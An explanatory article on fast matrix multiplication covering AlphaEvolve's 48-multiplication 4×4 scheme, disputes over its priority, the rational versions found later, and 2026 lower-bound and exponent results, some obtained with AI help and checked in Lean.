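AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 of the 54 formats that DeepMind tried, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. Besides the 4×4 case, it lowered the count for ⟨3,4,6⟩ from 56 to 54, for ⟨3,4,7⟩ from 66 to 63 and for ⟨4,5,6⟩ from 93 to 90. The first two improvements give exponents of about 2.798 and 2.805, just below Strassen's 2.807. Kauers and Wood independently found a scheme with 90 multiplications for ⟨4,5,6⟩ at about the same time.

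One of the 14 improvements, the drop from 98 to 96 multiplications for ⟨4,4,8⟩, follows directly from the 48 for ⟨4,4,4⟩, because a 4×4 matrix times a 4×8 matrix is two 4×4 products. The new schemes for ⟨3,4,7⟩, ⟨4,4,4⟩ and ⟨4,4,8⟩ use complex coefficients, while the others use only integers and half-integers.

For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, AlphaEvolve equaled the existing records of 23 and 93 multiplications. It fell short of the record in two formats. For 6×6 matrices it reached 156, compared with the 153 that Moosbauer and Poole had found by searching only symmetric schemes. Beyond 5×5, the evolved programs often ran out of memory on a single accelerator chip. For ⟨4,4,9⟩ it reached 108, compared with Smirnov's 104. Smirnov's scheme has coefficients that involve √161, and Moran and colleagues proved that no change of basis makes them all rational. A search that rounds everything to half-integers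 would be unlikely to find such a scheme.

### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

According to Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, *AlphaEvolve*, the new scheme improves on Strassen's, "previously known as the best in this setting". The paper makes the stronger claim that finding a scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications over any field of characteristic 0 had been an open problem for 56 years. In a field of characteristic 0, such as the rational, real or complex numbers, repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. In GF(2), 1 + 1 = 0, so AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme over that field does not contradict the claim.

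The commutative methods of Winograd and Waksman are not counterexamples either, because they do not work recursively. Novikov and colleagues exclude such methods in a footnote for this reason.

Kaporin's work is a much more serious problem for the claim. Kaporin (2024), in *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares*, used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to rewrite the Brent equations, then searched for complex solutions by minimizing the squared error. The program that AlphaEvolve started from uses the same general approach, but Kaporin used no language model. Another 2024 paper by Kaporin, *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, cites a file in which Kaporin verified a complex-valued scheme for 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications.

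Later papers treat Kaporin's scheme as an earlier result. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, say in a footnote that Kaporin had announced "a previous similar result". Moran and colleagues analyze both AlphaEvolve's scheme and Kaporin's, which they list as another 48-multiplication scheme over the complex numbers.

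Novikov and colleagues do not cite Kaporin. Their paper had not been revised as of May 2026, and its abstract still described the result as the first improvement in 56 years. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, a page that poses the next step as a challenge, Epoch AI also credits AlphaEvolve with the first complex scheme.

DeepMind's claim to have been first appears to be wrong if it refers to reporting a complex 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications. A narrower claim, that AlphaEvolve's was the first such scheme shown to be exact, could be defended, but DeepMind did not make it. The title of Kaporin's verification file describes the scheme as correct "up to the floating point tolerance", meaning to the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. An approximate solution does not by itself prove that an exact one exists nearby. AlphaEvolve's coefficients are simple exact numbers,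 so anyone can check every equation without rounding error.

AlphaEvolve's scheme is different from Kaporin's, however. The follow-up work shows that a change of basis can remove the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme but not from Kaporin's, so no change of basis can turn one scheme into the other.

### Removing the complex numbers

Within weeks of the announcement, Dumas and colleagues found a version of AlphaEvolve's scheme with rational coefficients. They used the fact that AB = (AV)(V⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix V. Applying a scheme to AV and V⁻¹B therefore gives the same answer with the same number of products, but each product uses different combinations of the entries of A and B. One can also multiply A on the left and B on the right by other invertible matrices and undo this at the end.

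Such a change can introduce complex numbers that a scheme does not need. As an illustration, Dumas and colleagues rewrote Strassen's scheme so that its first factor became a₁₁ − i·a₂₂, where i is the square root of −1. They then did the reverse for AlphaEvolve's scheme, looking for matrices that would remove every i. They found suitable ones by using the scheme's symmetries and "educated guesses". One of the 48 products in the resulting scheme is

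(a₂₁ − a₁₁ + a₃₁ − a₄₁)(b₁₂ − b₂₂ + b₁₄ − b₂₄),

and half of it goes, with a plus or minus sign, into each of four entries of C. Every fraction in the scheme has a denominator of 2, 4 or 8, so it works for any kind of number that can be divided by 2.

In February 2026, Moran and colleagues replaced the guesses with a systematic test. They write the three lists of coefficients for each product as matrices O, P and Q and multiply these to get a matrix M. A change of basis turns every M into XMX⁻¹, with the same X for all products. If some X makes all these matrices real, a single matrix S, satisfying one further condition, must turn every M into its complex conjugate (the same matrix with i replaced by −i). Such an S exists for AlphaEvolve's scheme and can be used to build a rational version. Kaporin's scheme has no suitable S, so it has no real equivalent.

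They also proved that AlphaEvolve's scheme has no integer equivalent. The proof uses the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, which does not change when M becomes XMX⁻¹. In an equivalent scheme with integer coefficients, the matrices M and their products would all have integer entries and therefore integer traces. In AlphaEvolve's scheme, each M has a trace of 1 or 2, but two of them have a product with trace 1/2, which no change of basis can alter.

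The University of Lille's catalogue of schemes lists 48 as the best known count for 4×4 matrices in its entry for the rational version, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*.

| Coefficients | Best known count | First reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GF(2) | 47 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| Integers | 49 | Strassen's scheme applied twice, 1969 |
| Rational numbers | 48 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 |
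| Complex numbers | 48 | Kaporin, 2024; exact coefficients from AlphaEvolve, 2025 |

### Accuracy and total cost

Fast schemes tend to increase rounding errors because they add and subtract so many entries. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) used a further change of basis to find a 48-multiplication scheme with smaller errors. For n×n matrices, the bound on its largest error grows as n^2.386, compared with n^2.628 for their 2025 scheme and n^2.772 for Strassen's.

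That ranking depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices. These figures use the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With the largest entry instead, Strassen's scheme has the better bound, n^3.585 against n^3.904. But in tests on random matrices, the new scheme was almost always the most accurate of the fast schemes compared.

The number of additions also matters, because 48 multiplications give an exponent only slightly below Strassen's. Applied recursively to large n×n matrices, Strassen's original scheme takes about 7n^2.807 arithmetic operations, and the 2025 rational scheme takes about 11.7n^2.792. The 2025 scheme would therefore need fewer operations than Strassen's only once the matrices had nearly 10¹⁵ rows.

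Later work has reduced the additions considerably. The Lille catalogue lists a 2026 variant that takes about 7.4n^2.792 operations and starts to need fewer than Strassen's original scheme at a size below 100×100. But Winograd's version of Strassen's scheme uses 15 additions instead of 18, which lowers its constant from 7 to 6. The 48-multiplication scheme needs fewer operations than Winograd's version only when the matrices have at least about a million rows. The saving is therefore very small in practice, even before accounting for the time a computer takes to move numbers in and out of memory.

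### The challenge to reach 47

The research group Epoch AI has posed the challenge of finding a scheme for 4×4 matrices over the complex numbers with at most 47 multiplications. In August 2026 it was still marked as unsolved. A solution has to give its coefficients exactly, as rational numbers or as roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, so a numerical solution with decimal approximations, like the one Kaporin verified, would need more work to qualify.

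Epoch AI rates the problem "moderately interesting" and names two risks. 48 may be the minimum, in which case no solution exists, though Epoch AI considers this unlikely. Someone might also solve the problem just by using more computing power, without learning anything about why the scheme works.

### Davis's doubts

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, responded soon after the announcement with *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025). Davis doubted that the matrix multiplication schemes had practical value or much theoretical interest, but praised the range of problems the system could handle and the fact that it needed only thousands of language-model outputs, where its predecessor FunSearch had needed millions.

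The main reason was the complex coefficients. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. Davis therefore calculated that, for real matrices, the new scheme could take from 50 real multiplications, if only one of the 48 products was complex, to 144, if all were. This was a good objection to the scheme as published, but it no longer applied once the rational version appeared later that month. The small saving in total operations is now a stronger reason to doubt the scheme's practical value.

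Davis also noted that the exponent of 2.792 is far above the 2.37 of the best theoretical methods then known, but acknowledged that those methods were completely impractical. They also have little bearing on the count for 4×4 matrices.

The doubts about tuning are harder to dismiss. AlphaEvolve has many optional settings for its prompts and evaluators, and Davis pointed out that finding good ones could take a lot of skill and experimentation, so it was unclear how well the system worked "out of the box". He asked DeepMind to publish how much human time and computing the results took, and how many attempts it made with different settings, including failed ones.

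The evidence since then is mixed. Google DeepMind says that it set up most of its experiments on other mathematical problems within hours. Novikov and colleagues say that the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program, although they got better results for some other formats by adding their own ideas to that program. However, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. Setup may be quick for one problem and slow for another, and a simple starting program does not show how many versions of the evaluator or the prompt came before the successful run.

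When Davis first wrote the comments, nobody outside Google could test AlphaEvolve. Other developers have since released open-source programs that work similarly, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to customers.

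## What was proved in 2026 about the fewest multiplications possible

A record shows that a number of multiplications is enough, but fewer might also work. Until 2026, 2×2 was the largest square format with a known minimum. In October 2026, Tejasvi Singh Tomar proved that multiplying 3×3 matrices over GF(2) takes at least 23 multiplications, so Laderman's 1976 scheme uses the fewest possible over that field. In November, OpenAI proved that ω, the exponent for very large matrices, is exactly 9/4.

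### Why lower bounds had barely moved

Proving a lower bound means ruling out every scheme with fewer products, which is much harder than checking a single scheme. A 3×3 scheme with 22 products has 22 × 27 = 594 coefficients. Over GF(2) each coefficient is 0 or 1, which allows about 10¹⁷⁹ combinations, and over the rational numbers there are infinitely many. A failed search therefore proves a lower bound only if it covers every case. In *Lower Bound of 22 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over ℤ*, Rudich and Rousseau (2026) set out to build a program that would search every case directly, inspired by earlier work with constraint programming and SAT solvers. They note that those methods are good at finding schemes, but that proving none exists is much harder.

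General arguments cover every case but give weak bounds. In 2003, Markus Bläser proved that every scheme for ⟨n,m,n⟩ with m ≥ n ≥ 3 uses at least 2mn + 2n − m − 2 multiplications, whatever its coefficients. For 3×3 matrices this gives 19, which is four below Laderman's count and was the best lower bound known until March 2026.

### From 19 to 22 over GF(2)

The 2026 proofs build on the substitution method, which goes back to the 1960s. Suppose one product in a scheme for computing AB has a₁₁ as its left factor. When a₁₁ = 0, that product is zero, so the remaining products are enough to compute AB. If this restricted case takes at least 21 products, then a scheme with 22 products can have a₁₁ as a left factor at most once. More generally, if computing AB takes at least R products when A satisfies a given set of conditions, then at most r − R of the left factors in a scheme with r products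 can be zero under those conditions.

In March 2026, Wang turned this into an automated method. Over GF(2), a condition requires some entries of A to add up to 0. Up to symmetry there are 496 sets of conditions, ranging from no conditions to nine independent ones, which force every entry of A to be 0. Wang found a lower bound on the number of multiplications needed under each set. With no conditions, the problem is ordinary 3×3 multiplication, and the bound was 20. The method also gave lower bounds of 25 for ⟨3,3,4⟩ and 29 for ⟨3,4,4⟩.

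Two proofs of the lower bound of 21 followed in September, within ten days of each other. Wang (2026), in *A Lower Bound of 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂*, enumerated the ways the left factors could be distributed without breaking the limits. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, added an argument about what kinds of matrices the left factors can be, and checked their proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

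Rudich and Rousseau then raised the lower bound for 3×3 products over GF(2) to 22. They first searched for good schemes for the restricted tasks to see which of Wang's lower bounds might still be raised. In the end they had the exact minimum for 359 of the 496 tasks. A 3×3 scheme beats Strassen's exponent only if it uses 21 multiplications or fewer. Since any integer scheme also works over GF(2), their result means that no 3×3 scheme with integer coefficients can beat Strassen's exponent.

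### Tomar's proof that 22 is impossible

Tomar shows that no choice of 22 different left factors leads to a working scheme with 22 products over GF(2). The left factor, the first factor in a product, is a sum of some of the nine entries of A, so it can be written as a 3×3 matrix of 0s and 1s that marks which entries it includes. There are 511 nonzero matrices of this kind and about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to pick 22 different ones.

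The proof first tightens the limits on how many first factors can satisfy each set of conditions. Tomar raised the lower bounds for 111 of the 496 tasks, including the bound for matrices with a₁₁ = 0, which rose from 20 to 21. This bound and Rudich and Rousseau's bounds for the other kinds of single condition together imply that no first factor can occur twice.

Another constraint comes from the ranks of the first factors, meaning their ordinary matrix ranks, which are 1, 2 or 3 for 3×3 matrices. Yang and colleagues had rearranged the matrix multiplication tensor into a 27×27 matrix of full rank. Each product in a scheme contributes a matrix with the same rank as its first factor, so the ranks of the first factors must add up to at least 27. Tomar raised this minimum to 28 for schemes with 22 products and also excluded several combinations of ranks.

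A program then built sets of first factors one matrix at a time. It dropped a set as soon as the set broke a limit, or when one of the problem's 56,448 symmetries turned the set into one that the program would cover elsewhere. After about 3.4 billion steps, 75,327,600 complete sets remained.

In the proofs of 21, the limits on the first factors were enough to rule out every possibility. At 22, some sets of first factors survive those limits, so Tomar had to refute each one. The program tries to fill in the missing second and third factors one product at a time, tracking the part of the tensor not yet accounted for. If the rank of that remainder is higher than the unfinished products could supply, the program abandons the attempt. None of the sets could be completed. As a test, Tomar gave the same program the first factors of a known scheme with 23 products, and it found a way to complete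 them.

### Checking the proof, and AI's part in it

Lean normally verifies every step of a proof with its small core, the kernel. The kernel is slow, so Tomar's first formal proof ran the largest checks as compiled code, which is 100 to 1,000 times faster but requires trusting the compiler as well. Tomar also found that Lean accepted a proof of a false statement when it used a compiled library left over from an earlier version of a toy checker. The real proof records a digital fingerprint of every library to guard against this.

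A second formal proof avoids the problem because Lean's kernel does all the checking. It took about 530,000 processor-hours, or roughly 60 years on one processor, and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Tomar deleted the detailed certificates after the checks, so anyone repeating the whole verification must first regenerate them with the published programs.

Tomar chose the problem and credits AI tools with "central technical contributions". The tools, which the paper does not name, helped plan the proof, find and prove the results, and write the search programs and both Lean versions. For Rudich and Rousseau's proof of 22, Anthropic's Claude wrote the search code and most of the roughly million-line Lean proof. The two researchers designed the roughly 1,000 lines that state the definitions and main theorems. A reader has to understand only those lines, since Lean checks the rest.

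### What remains open for 3×3 matrices

Tomar's result means that 23 is the exact minimum over GF(2) and for integer coefficients. Laderman's scheme is one of many that reach it. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, counts at least 78,634 schemes with 23 multiplications, no two of which are related by a symmetry.

The proof does not cover schemes that divide by 2. Allowing such division lowers the best known 4×4 count from 49 to 48, and it could lower the 3×3 count too. Tomar put the 3×3 minimum over the rational or complex numbers between 19 and 23. A month later, Perminov gave the range as 21 to 23, citing a proof covering every field that was posted on GitHub by Andrey Ivanov in October. If Ivanov's proof is right, the only possible improvements are 21 and 22, and a scheme with 21 would still beat Strassen's exponent.

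### Shorter proofs with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

Tomar's method needs a finite list of possible factors, so it does not extend to the rational or complex numbers. For formats with one dimension equal to 2, language models helped find much shorter proofs that work over every field. *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n, 2, m) matrix multiplication* (Jason Yang, 2026) builds on a proof that Shitov found using GPT-5.6. It shows that ⟨2,2,m⟩ takes at least 7m/2 multiplications. Hopcroft and Kerr's schemes already reach this count, which for m = 2 equals the 7 multiplications in Strassen's algorithm.

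The proof works by counting dimensions. In a scheme with R products, a linear map combines the R results into the 2m entries of C. Since C can be any 2×m matrix, the lists of R numbers that this map sends to zero form a space of dimension R − 2m. Yang's simplified version then uses a one-to-one linear map from a space of dimension 3m into pairs of such lists. Such a map can exist only if 3m ≤ 2(R − 2m), so R is at least 7m/2.

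Yang used GPT-6 to extend the argument to ⟨3,2,m⟩, first proving a lower bound of 24m/5, rounded up. Tsyganov and colleagues (2026) soon proved in *A lower bound for ⟨3,2,m⟩ matrix multiplication* that the count must exceed 24m/5, which raised the bound for m = 5 from 24 to 25. Yang's final bound, (24m + 2)/5 rounded up, raised the bound for m = 6 from 29 to 30. Hopcroft and Kerr's schemes again match the bounds for m = 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the minimum counts are exactly 15, 20, 25 and 30. Yang's bounds of 25 for ⟨4,2,4⟩ and 31 for ⟨4,2,5⟩ are each one below the best known count.

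### The exponent for large matrices

For 40 years, every improvement in the bound on ω relied on the laser method, which extracts large matrix products from high powers of a fixed small tensor. Recent versions of the method obtain the bound by numerically solving a difficult optimization problem. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

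Dupont and colleagues achieved about 60% of that gain before using AlphaEvolve. They rewrote the problem to run on GPUs and solved a larger version by gradient descent, with about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. AlphaEvolve then modified their optimization program and found the rest. The researchers thought this approach could bring further modest gains, but that larger ones would probably need "new mathematical ideas".

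OpenAI's models supplied such ideas within two months. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a bound on the exponent of 2.258 over the complex numbers in late September, and one of 9/4 = 2.25 on 2 October.

The proof that ω ≤ 9/4 starts from the fact that multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b takes only a + b − 1 multiplications, at least on average over many such products. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. It measures how much matrix multiplication a polynomial product contains, on a scale where ⟨n,m,p⟩ counts as nmp, its schoolbook number of multiplications. If one polynomial grows from a coefficients to about 4a, the product has room for three separate products of the original size, so the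 measure at least triples. The measure also grows more and more slowly as that polynomial lengthens, so its growth at length a is at least as fast as its average growth between a and 4a. Adding 1% to the length therefore adds at least (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 2/3 of a percent to the measure. Lengthening both polynomials together doubles this to 4/3, so the measure reaches at least a^(4/3). A task that takes R multiplications has a measure of at most R^(3/ω), so a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω). For large a this requires 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, or ω ≤ 9/4.

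Even without polynomials, the new way of adding up such contributions improves on the laser method. Doğan and colleagues applied it to a small tensor that Strassen had studied in 1987 and got a bound of about 2.3211, lower than any the laser method had produced.

Other mathematicians soon re-proved the 9/4 bound and extended it from the complex numbers to every field. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) both give an actual algorithm, which OpenAI's proof did not. Pass recovers c + 2 polynomial products (one of them only in part) from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials, then repeats this in many variables to build a recursive scheme like Strassen's for very large blocks. With c = 10, the exponent can get arbitrarily close to 2.367, and it approaches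 9/4 as c grows.

On 24 November, OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also the lower limit. The theorem applies to arithmetic circuits, which compute the product from the entries by fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. For n×n matrices, these circuits need at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, however many additions they use. According to Maier, the proof shows that a faster method would allow networks that test whether all the words in a list are different to be compressed repeatedly, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. Earlier lower bounds were constant multiples of n², so they could not rule out ω = 2, the value many researchers expected.

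### What 9/4 means for 4×4 matrices

No scheme can have an exponent below ω, so a 4×4 scheme needs at least 23 multiplications (4^(9/4) ≈ 22.6, rounded up). This bound is far too low to decide whether anyone can beat the record of 48.

Bläser's 2003 formula gives a much better lower bound of 34, which appears to be the best known for 4×4 matrices. The n^(9/4) bound is weaker here because it is n² times the fourth root of n, which is only about 1.4 for n = 4, while Bläser's bound is slightly more than 2n². The table shows the remaining gap between the lower bounds and the record counts.

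| Format | Coefficients | Lower bound | Best known count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | any | 7 | 7 |
| 3×3 | GF(2) or integers | 23 | 23 |
| 3×3 | rational or complex | 21 (Ivanov) | 23 |
| 4×4 | GF(2) | 34 | 47 |
| 4×4 | integers | 34 | 49 |
| 4×4 | rational or complex | 34 | 48 |

Better 4×4 schemes could not have led to an exponent of 9/4, since even one with 34 multiplications would have an exponent of about 2.54. The proof of 9/4 also does not produce good small schemes. Pass calls the explicit algorithm "galactic", meaning its constants are too large for any practical use.
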